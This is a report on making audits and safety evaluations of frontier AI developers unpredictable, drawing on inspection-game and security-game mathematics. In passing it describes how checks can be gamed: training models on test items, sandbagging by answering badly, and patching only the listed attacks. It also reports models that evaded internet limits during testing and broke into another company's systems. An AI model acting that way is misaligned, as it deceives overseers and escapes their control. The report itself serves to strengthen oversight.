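# Random timing and content in safety evaluations of frontier AI

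## How frontier AI models are checked today, and what a developer can predict

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of large companies, here called developers, build them. A safety evaluation tests a model's behavior or abilities, such as whether it deceives its users or can help someone make a weapon. An audit examines the company, including its records and working habits, to determine whether it did what it promised. In this report, an auditor is anyone who examines the developer from outside, whether a private research group, a government institute or a regulator. A check is a single occasion when an auditor tests a model or examines the company's safety practices.

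Developers know a good deal about these checks beforehand, often including the date. A company that knows when auditors are coming and what they will ask can prepare for the visit instead of being careful all year. Auditors in other fields have addressed this by choosing dates and targets at random. Whether that would work for frontier AI depends first on what developers can predict now.

### What evaluators test, and who they are

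O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* divides evaluations into two types. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as how accurately it answers questions about synthesising biological agents, or how well it finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has the choice, such as whether it disables oversight to avoid a shutdown or hides information that its users would want. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations also lists tests of safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitors meant to keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities) and comparisons of several models under equivalent conditions.

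The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three tiers of testing, requiring increasing effort. In the first, software gives the model questions or multi-step tasks and grades the answers. These automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. If they reveal something worrying, specialists spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand. The third tier takes several weeks. Experts try to get harmful help from the model, which is called red-teaming, and researchers may run a trial to test whether people with the model do better at a task than people without it.

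Developers test their own models and invite some outsiders to test them too. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside laboratories early versions of its models before release and let them use their own methods. The outsiders include government institutes and non-profit groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Most have worked through an API, a remote connection through which they can query the model and see its answers but learn little about the company. The exception is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators get employee-like access inside the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four such arrangements in November 2026.

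### The timing rules now in force

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8. The report covers its public models and the riskier of its internal ones, as they stood on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The policy also calls for an extra analysis between reports if Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of high-stakes misbehaviour or of automating AI research. In the second case, the company has 30 days to produce the analysis.

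Outsiders play a smaller part. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, which is a narrower question than whether the results were safe. A Risk Report must have outside review if it both covers a model past the policy's threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers of the public version to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

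An earlier version of the policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished one round three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed and poorer testing (Anthropic, 2026). A fixed date can therefore make testing worse, in addition to giving the developer advance notice.

OpenAI ties its tests to deployments. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model it plans to release, to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to major changes in how it deploys an existing model. Each of these goes through automated evaluations before deployment. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can ask for deeper work. If OpenAI decides a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will bring in third parties "when available and feasible".

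The framework also sets capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes how the company ran additional evaluations because it had judged that its Astra model might be near the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and concluded that the model had reached it. These rules may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way. A separate document for legal compliance, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that risk assessment "may" happen at any point in a model's life, including after deployment.

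In the 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind commits to including "external evaluations" in its risk assessments "as appropriate". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes that phrase alongside the equivalent clauses from Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies decide for themselves when an outside evaluation is needed, and none of the clauses lets an outsider choose the date.

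Public rules go further in requiring outside evaluators. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits developers who sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (safety and security chapter, Appendix 3.5). The clause does not set a date for these evaluations.

Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to hire a third party for an annual audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on July 6, 2026, as part of Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in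 the previous year. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, list material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the audit methods. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. These penalties are small compared with the revenue threshold, so publicity may well be the stronger sanction.

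Auditors are also brought in after accidents. The Illinois law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate how the models had behaved. Charnock and colleagues report that the work was planned for two days but took six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits after early drafts showed gaps.

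### Four ways to set a date

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four ways of deciding when a review takes place, and the rules above fall under three of them.

An *ad hoc* check is one that a developer and an auditor agree to hold with no promise of another. In March 2026, for example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Such checks are easy to arrange, but a developer can choose to invite auditors when it expects good results.

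A *periodic* check follows a fixed schedule, as with the Illinois audit and Anthropic's annual review of procedure.

An *event-based* check follows a trigger that the parties have defined in advance, such as a large gain in capability, wider permissions for AI agents, or a serious incident. OpenAI's tests before deployment are an example. Most triggers are visible only from inside the company, so the developer usually learns of them first, and the auditor depends on the developer to report them honestly and promptly. When the trigger is a release, the developer also decides when it occurs.

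An *unannounced* check is a spot check on a random date. The developer knows that a review could come within some agreed period, but not on which day. Nuclear and food inspectors routinely work this way. None of the AI clauses described above provides for unannounced checks.

### What a developer could do with advance knowledge

A developer may know the date, content or scope of a check in advance. The content is the test tasks and the auditor's questions, and the scope is the risk areas, systems and records that the auditor will cover. Each kind of knowledge lets the developer prepare in different ways.

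A company that knows which week an audit will happen can tidy its records, add people to the team that reviews alarms, coach its staff for interviews, and hold back a risky internal project until the auditor has gone. Charnock and colleagues say that a regular schedule could allow a company to curate documents and influence staff, but they do not cite a case of this at an AI company.

Some preparation is healthy. Levi and colleagues, writing as lawyers for prospective clients, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one, so they can find and fix problems early. A developer that permanently repairs its incident log after a trial audit has done what the legislature wanted. But a known audit date also lets a developer repair the log only for the month of the audit, and it might receive the same audit report as one that made the repair permanent.

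Anthropic's policy partly addresses the gap between reports. Each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy departures since the previous report, even temporary ones, from the safety practices the company had described. It must also review decisions made in that period to use risky models internally. But the company writes the reports, so an outsider would still rely largely on the company's own account of what happened between them.

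A developer that knows the content of a test can train for it. The simplest way is to train the model on the test tasks or close copies of them, which raises the score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. The AI Security Institute guards against an unintentional version of this in its own work by having staff practise drawing out a model's abilities on one set of tasks and score it on another.

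In safety testing, though, a developer will often want a low score, because a high one on a dangerous capability brings extra duties. It could train the model to refuse the known questions or answer them badly, while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. OpenAI's framework deals with refusals by having staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, but a model trained to answer badly would be harder to spot. In tests of safeguards, a developer could block the specific attacks on the auditor's list but not similar ones. A developer could prepare in these ways for any published test set. It is harder to prepare for laboratories that bring their own methods, as OpenAI's outside testers do.

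A developer that knows which areas will be tested can neglect the others. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework and left it to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. There may be good reasons for such choices, and OpenAI gives some. Still, a company short of staff could use any published list of tested areas to see where its work would go unnoticed, and do less there.

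The Illinois audit will check developers against their own published frameworks, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The statute dictates some of the topics, including capability thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but each developer writes its own commitments, and modest commitments are easier to meet. The developer therefore knows the audit's scope in advance and also helps to set it.

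A check needs fresh questions so that the developer can't have trained on them, and a surprise date so that it can't clean up its logs the week before.

All of this concerns company staff who prepare for a check. Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test while taking it, is a separate problem. Staff learn of a check from calendars, contracts and requests for access, while a model can use only what it is shown, such as an artificial-looking task. An unannounced audit could therefore still use a test that the model recognises immediately.

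### A coin in one hand

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, has a standard way of handling problems like this. A children's game introduces its terms. One player hides a coin in the left or right hand, and the other guesses which. The guesser wins one coin from the hider if the guess is right and loses one if it is wrong.

A *strategy* is a rule for playing, such as "always hide it in the left hand". A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. If the hider always uses the left hand, the guesser's best response is to guess left every time, which wins every round. A hider who strictly alternates hands also loses every round once the guesser notices the pattern.

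Suppose the hider picks the left hand with probability *p*. Guessing "left" wins a coin with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 coins per round. Guessing "right" earns an average of 1 − 2*p*. If *p* is 0.7, the guesser can say "left" every time and make an average of 0.4 coins per round. Both guesses average zero only when *p* = ½, and then no way of guessing beats any other. A rule like the hider's, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, is called a *mixed strategy*.

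The hider can announce that the odds are even and lose nothing, as long as the guesser doesn't know which hand holds the coin this time. In checks on developers, the odds correspond to the *audit policy*, the rule that sets the probabilities of checks. The hand corresponds to the *draw*, the dates, test items or scope that the rule picks. *Commitment* means binding oneself to a strategy before the other side acts. A hider who openly commits to the left hand loses every round, while one who commits to a fair toss breaks even on average.

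Suppose an auditor will check a developer once, in one of two weeks, and the developer can make itself presentable for only one of them. If the auditor announces the week, the developer is ready every time. If the auditor chooses the week by tossing a fair coin and keeps the result secret, the auditor sees the company as it ordinarily is half the time. If the auditor instead chooses secretly among 52 weeks, each equally likely, the developer's one week of preparation coincides with the check one time in 52.

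An audit differs from the coin game in that a disaster would leave both the developer and its auditor worse off, whereas in the game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Unlike the guesser, a developer can also prepare for every week by being careful all the time, which is what the auditor wants. Whether it will do so depends on what constant care costs and on what happens to a company that an auditor catches being careless.

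## The case for random timing: why a fixed schedule can be beaten

The mathematics of surprise checks comes largely from arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written at the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. These could be products from an assembly line under a treaty that limits military production, or earth tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. The other side knows about the inspections and may try to break the treaty without being caught. Michael Maschler extended the analysis in 1966 to inspectors who announce the odds of an inspection in advance.

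A second line of work came from engineering. In 1961 Derman asked how to schedule checks on a machine that may break down unnoticed at an unknown time. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, replaced the machine with an opponent who chooses the worst moment for the inspector.

Game theorists call all of these models inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 survey, covers their use in monitoring nuclear material and, later, in the missile, troop and chemical weapons treaties after 1985. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), adds uses in accounting, insurance and environmental protection.

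### One violation and a few checks

Suppose an auditor can make *K* checks in *T* weeks, and a developer plans to break a rule in exactly one of those weeks, for example by running a risky internal model without the monitoring it promised. A check will find the violation only if it happens in that week.

If the developer knows the schedule, it picks a week without a check and the auditor never catches it. This is true of any known schedule that leaves at least one week free, so 51 announced checks in 52 weeks catch this developer no more often than one does.

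If the auditor instead draws the *K* weeks at random, with every set of *K* weeks equally likely, and keeps the result secret, each week has a *K*/*T* chance of being checked. As in the coin game, knowing the odds doesn't help a violator choose a week, because every week is equally risky. With four checks in 52 weeks, the auditor has a 4/52 chance of catching the violation, or about 7.7%.

If the developer also picks its week at random, the auditor can't improve its chances by choosing weeks differently. Each week has a 1/*T* chance of containing the violation, so any *K* weeks the auditor chooses will include it with probability *K*/*T*. The auditor can guarantee itself at least that probability by choosing at random, and the developer can keep it from doing better by also choosing at random. Game theorists call *K*/*T* the value of the game. The two random rules are *minimax* strategies,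 which means each gives its player the best result it can be sure of against any opponent.

If an accidental violation is equally likely to happen in any week, regardless of the audit schedule, then auditing any *K* of the *T* weeks finds it with probability *K*/*T*, whether or not the auditor publishes the dates. In this model, random timing catches accidental violations as often as a fixed schedule does, and it raises the chance of catching a planned one from zero to *K*/*T*.

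A real developer would notice checks as they happened, and might wait to see how many the auditor had left. Waiting doesn't help a developer that has to commit its violation at some point. Ferguson and Melolidakis explain in *On the Inspection Game* that the value of the game is still *K*/*T* and that both players can ignore what they learn during play. The chance of a check next week is the number of checks left divided by the number of weeks left. Each check the developer sees lowers that chance and each quiet week raises it, and on average the two effects cancel.

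Waiting does help a developer that is also free to stay honest. It can wait until the auditor has used its last check and then break the rule, or stay honest throughout if that chance never comes. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the auditor's best probabilities for this case. Suppose the auditor has one check in four weeks, and the developer gains 1 for a violation the auditor misses and loses 4 for one it catches. If the check is equally likely in each week, a developer that waits can violate safely whenever the check falls in the first three weeks, so it gains 0.75 on average without any risk. The auditor does best with a 1/8 chance of checking in each of the first three weeks and a 5/8 chance in the last. This halves the waiting developer's average gain to 0.375, and no other probabilities would hold the developer's best strategy to a lower average.

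The known quota is a weakness because once the auditor has used it up, the developer knows there will be no more checks until the period ends. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the chance of a check each week instead of the number of checks in a year. Von Stengel mentions a similar idea for treaties, which could specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public randomising device.

### When cutting corners stops paying

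An auditor would rather prevent violations than catch them, so a 7.7% chance of catching one may still be useful. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines a violation as deterred when the inspected party expects to gain less from it than from behaving legally. The number of checks needed for deterrence depends on how much the party stands to gain or lose.

Let a careful week be worth zero to the developer. Cutting corners for a week gains it *g* if the auditor misses this, and costs it *p* if the auditor catches it. (In the coin game *p* stood for a probability, and here it is the penalty.) A check catches a careless developer with probability *d*. If the chance of a check in any given week is *x*, the auditor catches a careless week with probability *xd*, and the developer can expect

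(1 − *xd*)*g* − *xdp* = *g* − *xd*(*g* + *p*).

This is negative, so that carelessness doesn't pay, when

*x* > *g* / (*d*(*g* + *p*)).

With *g* = 1, *p* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, the threshold is 1/(0.8 × 5), or 25%.

An auditor could reach an average check rate of 25% by announcing a check every fourth week. In the 13 weeks of the year with a check, a developer would expect 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 from cutting corners, a far larger loss than is needed to deter it, so it takes care. In the other 39 weeks, it gains 1 each time it cuts corners.

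If the auditor instead checks with 26% probability each week, carelessness has an expected payoff of −0.04 every week, so a developer that follows its interests is careful all year. The auditor makes about 13.5 checks a year on average instead of 13, so nearly all of the improvement comes from hiding the dates.

*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) describes how surprise inspections expose restaurants to the risk of a penalty for violations at all times, and how a restaurant that can tell when a visit is unlikely escapes much of that risk.

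This works only if the auditor makes a fresh draw each week. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a check this week given that none has come yet, then stays at 26% whatever has happened before. If the auditor instead uses the more natural-looking rule of picking one random week in every block of four, a developer checked in the first week of a block knows that the next three weeks are free. On average this rule leaves 1.5 free weeks per block, or 19.5 a year, which is half as many as the announced schedule leaves but still more than a third of the year.

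The threshold is very sensitive to the penalty. With *g* fixed at 1 and *d* at 0.8, the table shows how large a penalty a developer must fear for random checks of a given frequency to deter it.

| Average checks per year | Chance of a check each week | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 64 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 15.25 |
| 13 | 25% | 4 |
| 26 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 52 | 100% | 0.25 |

If a developer saves $100,000 for each week in which it neglects its safeguards, one random check a year deters it only if it expects to lose more than $6.4 million when the auditor catches it. With a penalty below $25,000, even a weekly check would not deter it. An auditor who spots carelessness only 40% of the time needs to check twice as often as one who spots it 80% of the time.

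Below the threshold, spreading checks evenly over the year does not deter cheating in any week, which is part of the case for announced checks. An auditor may also not know whether it is above or below the threshold. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that practitioners in nuclear inspection had not yet estimated what an operator would gain or lose by cheating. These gains and losses are unlikely to be easier to estimate for AI companies. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing ways to use a given number of checks than for deciding how many to make.

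### What commitment adds

If the random policy works, the developer is careful every week, so the auditor's checks find nothing but still cost money. An auditor who was free to decide each week whether to check would be tempted to skip it, and a developer that foresaw this would stop being careful.

We can work out the loss from this temptation by adding the auditor's side to the example. Suppose the auditor loses 1 unit for each check and 10 units for the harm done by each careless week that goes uncaught. Since a check misses carelessness one time in five, the auditor's average loss from checking a careless developer is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units.

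| | Developer is careful | Developer cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Developer 0, auditor −1 | Developer −3, auditor −3 |
| Auditor does not check | Developer 0, auditor 0 | Developer +1, auditor −10 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the developer is careful, the auditor prefers to save the resources a check would take. If the auditor doesn't check, the developer prefers to cut corners. If the developer cuts corners, the auditor prefers to check, and if the auditor checks, the developer prefers to be careful.

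The only stable outcome is for both to act at random. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The auditor checks 25% of the time, which leaves the developer indifferent between care and carelessness. The developer must be careless just often enough to keep the auditor willing to check. If the developer is careless with probability *y*, the auditor loses an average of 1 + 2*y* by checking and 10*y* by not checking. These losses are equal when *y* is 1/8, so the developer is careless in about 6.5 weeks of the year and the auditor loses an average of 1.25 a week.

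If the auditor instead commits in advance to a rate just above 25%, the developer's best response is to be careful every week. The auditor's average loss falls to about 0.25, all of it from running the checks, though the number of checks has hardly changed. The developer is no worse off, because its expected payoff is still zero, as it was in the equilibrium.

Maschler found this effect in 1966, and von Stengel proves it for a developer that may plan several violations over a longer period. An inspector who commits to a strategy in advance inspects with the same probability as one who can't, but the developer then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain.

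This arrangement is called inspector leadership, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) argues that it suits inspections naturally. One reason, according to von Stengel, is that an inspector can declare how often it will inspect, but a party with a legal duty cannot openly declare that it will sometimes break the law.

A declaration alone isn't enough, however. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel, or another device with odds anyone can verify, deciding in each period whether the inspector visits. If an auditor promises a 26% chance of a visit but quietly skips visits that seem pointless, it is again playing the game without commitment, and the developer will eventually notice.

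### How long a violation lasts

The violations considered so far ended within a week. Others continue until somebody finds them, as when a company switches off a monitoring system and leaves it off. An auditor then wants to find the problem early, which changes the best odds.

Avenhaus and Krieger study this for nuclear plants, where inspectors take a full inventory at the end of each year and may make an unannounced visit in between. The year runs from time 0 to time 1. The inspectors make one interim check at time *t* and always check again at time 1. A violation that starts at time *s* lasts until the next check, so its duration is *t* − *s* if it starts before the interim check and 1 − *s* if it starts afterwards.

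If the developer knows *t*, it can start the violation at once and go undetected for a time *t*, or start just after the interim check and go undetected for 1 − *t*. The auditor's best choice is the midpoint, which makes these times equal, and the violation then lasts half a year.

Choosing a secret date with equal probability from the whole year is no improvement on a fixed schedule, because a developer that starts on January 1 will still meet the interim check after half a year on average. To do better, the auditor has to make early dates likely enough to hurt a developer that starts at once, while leaving enough chance of a later check to worry one that waits.

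The right balance follows from looking at a short delay. Let *h*(*t*) be the density of the check date, so that the check falls in a short interval of length ε after *t* with probability *h*(*t*)ε. Suppose a developer that was going to start at *s* puts it off by ε. In nearly every case this just shortens the violation by ε. But with probability *h*(*s*)ε the check falls within the delay, and the developer slips in behind it. A violation that the auditor would have found almost immediately now lasts until the end of the year, a gain of about 1 − *s*. The developer has no preference between the two dates if the gain and the loss are equal:

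*h*(*s*)ε × (1 − *s*) = ε, which gives *h*(*s*) = 1/(1 − *s*).

The auditor wants the developer to be indifferent between start dates. If some dates were better for the developer than others, it would choose the best one, so the auditor limits the damage by making them all equally good.

The probabilities have to add up to 1, which determines the last possible date *b*. The integral of 1/(1 − *t*) from 0 to *b* is −ln(1 − *b*), which equals 1 when *b* = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.632. In a calendar year, that is around August 19.

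Every start date up to *b* is equally good for the developer, so we can consider a start at time 0. The violation then lasts until the interim check, so its expected length is the average date of that check, which is the integral of *t*/(1 − *t*) from 0 to *b*. Since *t*/(1 − *t*) equals 1/(1 − *t*) − 1, the integral is 1 − *b* = 1/*e*, or about 0.368. A developer that starts later than *b* knows that the interim check has already happened, but the violation lasts less than 1/*e* because less than that fraction of the year remains.

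The developer can also guarantee an expected time of 1/*e*, so the auditor can't push it lower. The developer starts at once with probability 1/*e*, and otherwise picks a random date so that the chance of having started by time *s* is 1/(*e*(1 − *s*)), for *s* up to *b*. Against this rule, every check date up to *b* gives an expected time of 1/*e*, and later dates give a longer one. Diamond found both rules first, and Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, recover them as a special case of a more general model.

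The secret date thus cuts the expected length of a violation from 183 days to 134. To pick the date, the auditor draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and checks at time 1 − *e*^(−*u*). A draw of 0.5 gives a check around May 24.

The benefit is larger with two interim checks. If the visits are announced and evenly spaced, a violation can go undetected for a third of the year. Avenhaus and Krieger's best secret dates reduce the expected time to 0.214 of the year, or about 2.6 months. In their application, inspectors assume that turning spent reactor fuel into the metal parts of a bomb takes about three months. Two secret visits bring the expected time below that limit, whereas a single secret visit leaves it at 4.4 months.

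Auditors who can only come on certain dates still gain from random timing. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, calculates the expected time to detection when one interim check can fall on any of a limited number of evenly spaced dates. It is 0.458 of the year with three possible dates, 0.392 with twelve and 0.371 with a hundred. An auditor who can come in any month can therefore get most of the available improvement.

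The best odds also depend on the auditor's goal. With three quarterly dates, an auditor who wants to find violations as early as possible should choose them with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Avenhaus and Krieger show that the three dates should be equally likely, as in the *K*/*T* game, if a violation does its damage within one quarter and finding it later is useless.

All of these figures for secret dates assume that the developer doesn't react to the interim check, and Diamond's title refers to inspections that the other side can't observe. But a company would usually notice auditors in its offices, and if it can start its violation as soon as they leave, secrecy no longer gives the auditors an advantage. The company can toss a coin to decide whether to start on January 1 or right after the visit. The violation lasts *t* years in the first case and 1 − *t* years in the second, so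 it averages half a year whatever the date of the visit.

Rothenstein and Zamir's model covers the cases in between. In their model, inspecting an innocent operator raises a false alarm with some probability, and the alarm tells the operator that the year's only surprise inspection is over. If inspections never miss a violation, their formula gives 0.368 when there are no false alarms, 0.417 when half of such inspections cause one, and approaches 0.5 as the share nears 100%. The same numbers apply if a developer learns in some other way that the check has taken place.

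A constant weekly chance of a check solved the earlier problem of the known quota, but it helps less here. If random checks come at an average rate of one a year, with no limit on their number, a violation that starts on January 1 lasts an expected 0.63 of the year, since there may be no interim check. Matching a single announced check at the midpoint takes an average of about 1.6 random checks a year. For long-running violations that a developer can time around visible audits, the case for random dates is therefore much weaker than the 1/*e* result suggests.

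When the developer can't see the check, the shorter expected time to detection also lowers the penalty needed to deter a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger consider an operator who earns a steady income from a violation and pays a fixed penalty when the inspector finds it. If the violation is worth $10 million a year, the penalty must exceed $5 million when the operator knows the interim inspection date, but only about $3.7 million when the date is secret and drawn at random with the best odds for the inspector.

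### What the models assume

The developer in these games is rational, meaning that it knows the odds and chooses its best response. Avenhaus and Krieger defend this assumption as planning for the worst case. They compare it to airport security, which treats any handbag as possibly containing something forbidden, without suspecting its owner in particular. A company that is merely disorganised won't time its lapses around the audit calendar, so random dates have little advantage over announced ones for catching those lapses.

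Deterrence also requires that findings lead to penalties. If only half of an auditor's findings do, and the developer keeps its gain in the other cases, the effect on the deterrence formula is the same as halving *d*, and the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 50%. Avenhaus and Krieger raise a similar doubt about nuclear inspections, where a serious international response may take weeks or months after inspectors find a violation. For AI developers, the penalty could be a fine, a delayed release or bad publicity, and a company that expects to avoid all three even if it is caught has little reason to fear a check at any time.

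In the weekly games, a check reveals only what the developer is doing at the time. Lasting evidence weakens the case for random timing, because an announced check can then expose what happened in the weeks before it. If nobody has altered them, access logs and training records may show for months afterwards that a company ran a model without safeguards. They are less likely to show that the people who were supposed to review the alarms were working on something else.

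## The case for random scope: security games and the choice of what to test

Keeping the date of an audit secret does little good if the auditor examines the same things on every visit. A developer that expects questions about biology but never about cybersecurity can neglect cybersecurity all year. Most auditors don't have time to examine everything, so they could choose the scope of each check at random too.

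Equal odds worked in the simplest timing game because a violation was worth the same in any week. Risk areas differ in how much a developer saves by neglecting them and in how much harm that neglect can cause, so the auditor must also decide how to weight the odds.

### Targets, coverage and an attacker who studies the odds

Game theorists study this problem with Stackelberg security games. A defender has too few resources, such as guards or checkpoints, to protect every target. The defender moves first by committing to a mixed strategy, which places the resources at random according to set probabilities. This gives each target a coverage probability, the chance that it is protected when an attack comes. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the day's placements, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

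Each target has two payoffs for each side, one if the target is covered and one if it isn't. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the attacker gains 30 at an uncovered target and loses 10 at a covered one. If the target is covered with probability *c*, the attacker's expected gain is 30(1 − *c*) − 10*c* = 30 − 40*c*, which is negative once *c* exceeds 75%.

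In an AI audit, the targets are risk areas, the scarce resource is the auditor's time, and the attack is a developer's decision to neglect an area.

### Three risk areas and one check

Suppose an auditor can test one area per check and a developer neglects one area. If the auditor tests the neglected area, the developer gains nothing. Otherwise, the developer gains 6 for cybersecurity, 3 for biology or 2 for persuasion (a model's ability to manipulate people), and the auditor loses the same amount. The table shows the developer's expected gain under four audit policies.

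| Audit policy | Neglects cybersecurity | Neglects biology | Neglects persuasion | Auditor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always test cybersecurity | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal odds | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Odds in proportion to value (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) | 2.73 | 2.18 | 1.64 | 2.73 |
| Odds of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Randomizing with poorly chosen weights can be worse than not randomizing. Equal odds do worse than the completely predictable policy because they leave the most valuable area untested two-thirds of the time.

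Testing each area with odds in proportion to its value is better, but this method doesn't account for how the developer will respond. It puts 2/11 of the checks on persuasion, which the developer would not have chosen to neglect anyway, and those checks would do more good in cybersecurity.

The auditor can find the best odds by working backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. To hold the developer's gain to *v* in an area worth *u*, it must test that area with probability 1 − *v*/*u*. For *v* = 2, the probabilities are 2/3 for cybersecurity, 1/3 for biology and 0 for persuasion, which add up to exactly one check. A smaller *v* would take more than one. The developer can see that the auditor never tests persuasion, but it would gain only 2 by neglecting that area, no more than by neglecting either of the others.

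If the auditor can test two areas per check, odds of 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2 reduce the loss to 1. Equal odds with two areas leave a loss of 2, which the best odds achieve with one area, so in this example good weighting halves the testing needed to reach that loss.

So far, a developer caught neglecting an area has lost only what it gained from the neglect. Suppose it also incurs a penalty of 7. By the same reasoning as for weekly checks, neglecting an area is no longer worthwhile when the auditor tests it with probability above *u*/(*u* + 7). The thresholds for the three areas are 46.2%, 30% and 22.2%. Because these add up to 98.4%, which is less than 100%, one random test per check can deter neglect in all three areas, whereas a fixed test deters it only in the area it always covers.

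### ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game in August 2007. They had too few officers to put a checkpoint on every road into the airport and too few bomb-sniffing dogs to cover its eight terminals. They had previously run one checkpoint a day in a repeating order, with some random changes. Jain and colleagues report that the old schedules never used the same checkpoint two days in a row, so anyone who saw a checkpoint on Monday could predict that its road would be clear on Tuesday. Similarly, an auditor who avoids testing the same area twice in a row lets a developer predict one area that the next test will skip.

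The new software, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender doesn't know what type of attacker it faces. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) gives the example of a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist and an 80% chance of an amateur. Security experts estimate each type's payoffs. The software then finds the odds that give the police the best average result when each type of attacker chooses its best response.

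This takes a lot of computation. Older methods combined the attacker types into one opponent with a separate plan for every combination of choices. Four types choosing among eight terminals have 8⁴ = 4,096 such combinations. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), handles the types separately, which leaves 4 × 8 = 32 choices. In tests on the airport's dog patrols, with 784 possible deployments for the police, DOBSS solved games with four attacker types within 80 seconds, while an older method could not solve games with more than two types within 20 minutes.

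The solver assigns a probability to each whole deployment. In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three locations, and locations A and B matter far more than C. The software might choose A and B with 70% probability, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. A and B then each have an 85% chance of getting a checkpoint, and C has a 30% chance. The software randomly draws a deployment using these probabilities and shows the police the resulting schedule.

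Officers can override the schedule by forcing a checkpoint, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a group of time slots. ARMOR warns them when an override conflicts strongly with the odds, because frequent changes would undo the optimisation. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that officers rarely used overrides, but that including the option helped to win their acceptance. AI auditors would probably want a similar option, so they could follow up a whistleblower's tip without waiting for the draw to pick the right area.

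By January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles, according to Jain and colleagues.

The same research group built IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights. The service began a pilot program in October 2009. In a test with one week of data, the designers would have had to specify 10,284 payoffs for 2,571 flights. They cut this to 114 inputs by having experts rate attributes of flights and calculating the payoffs from the ratings.

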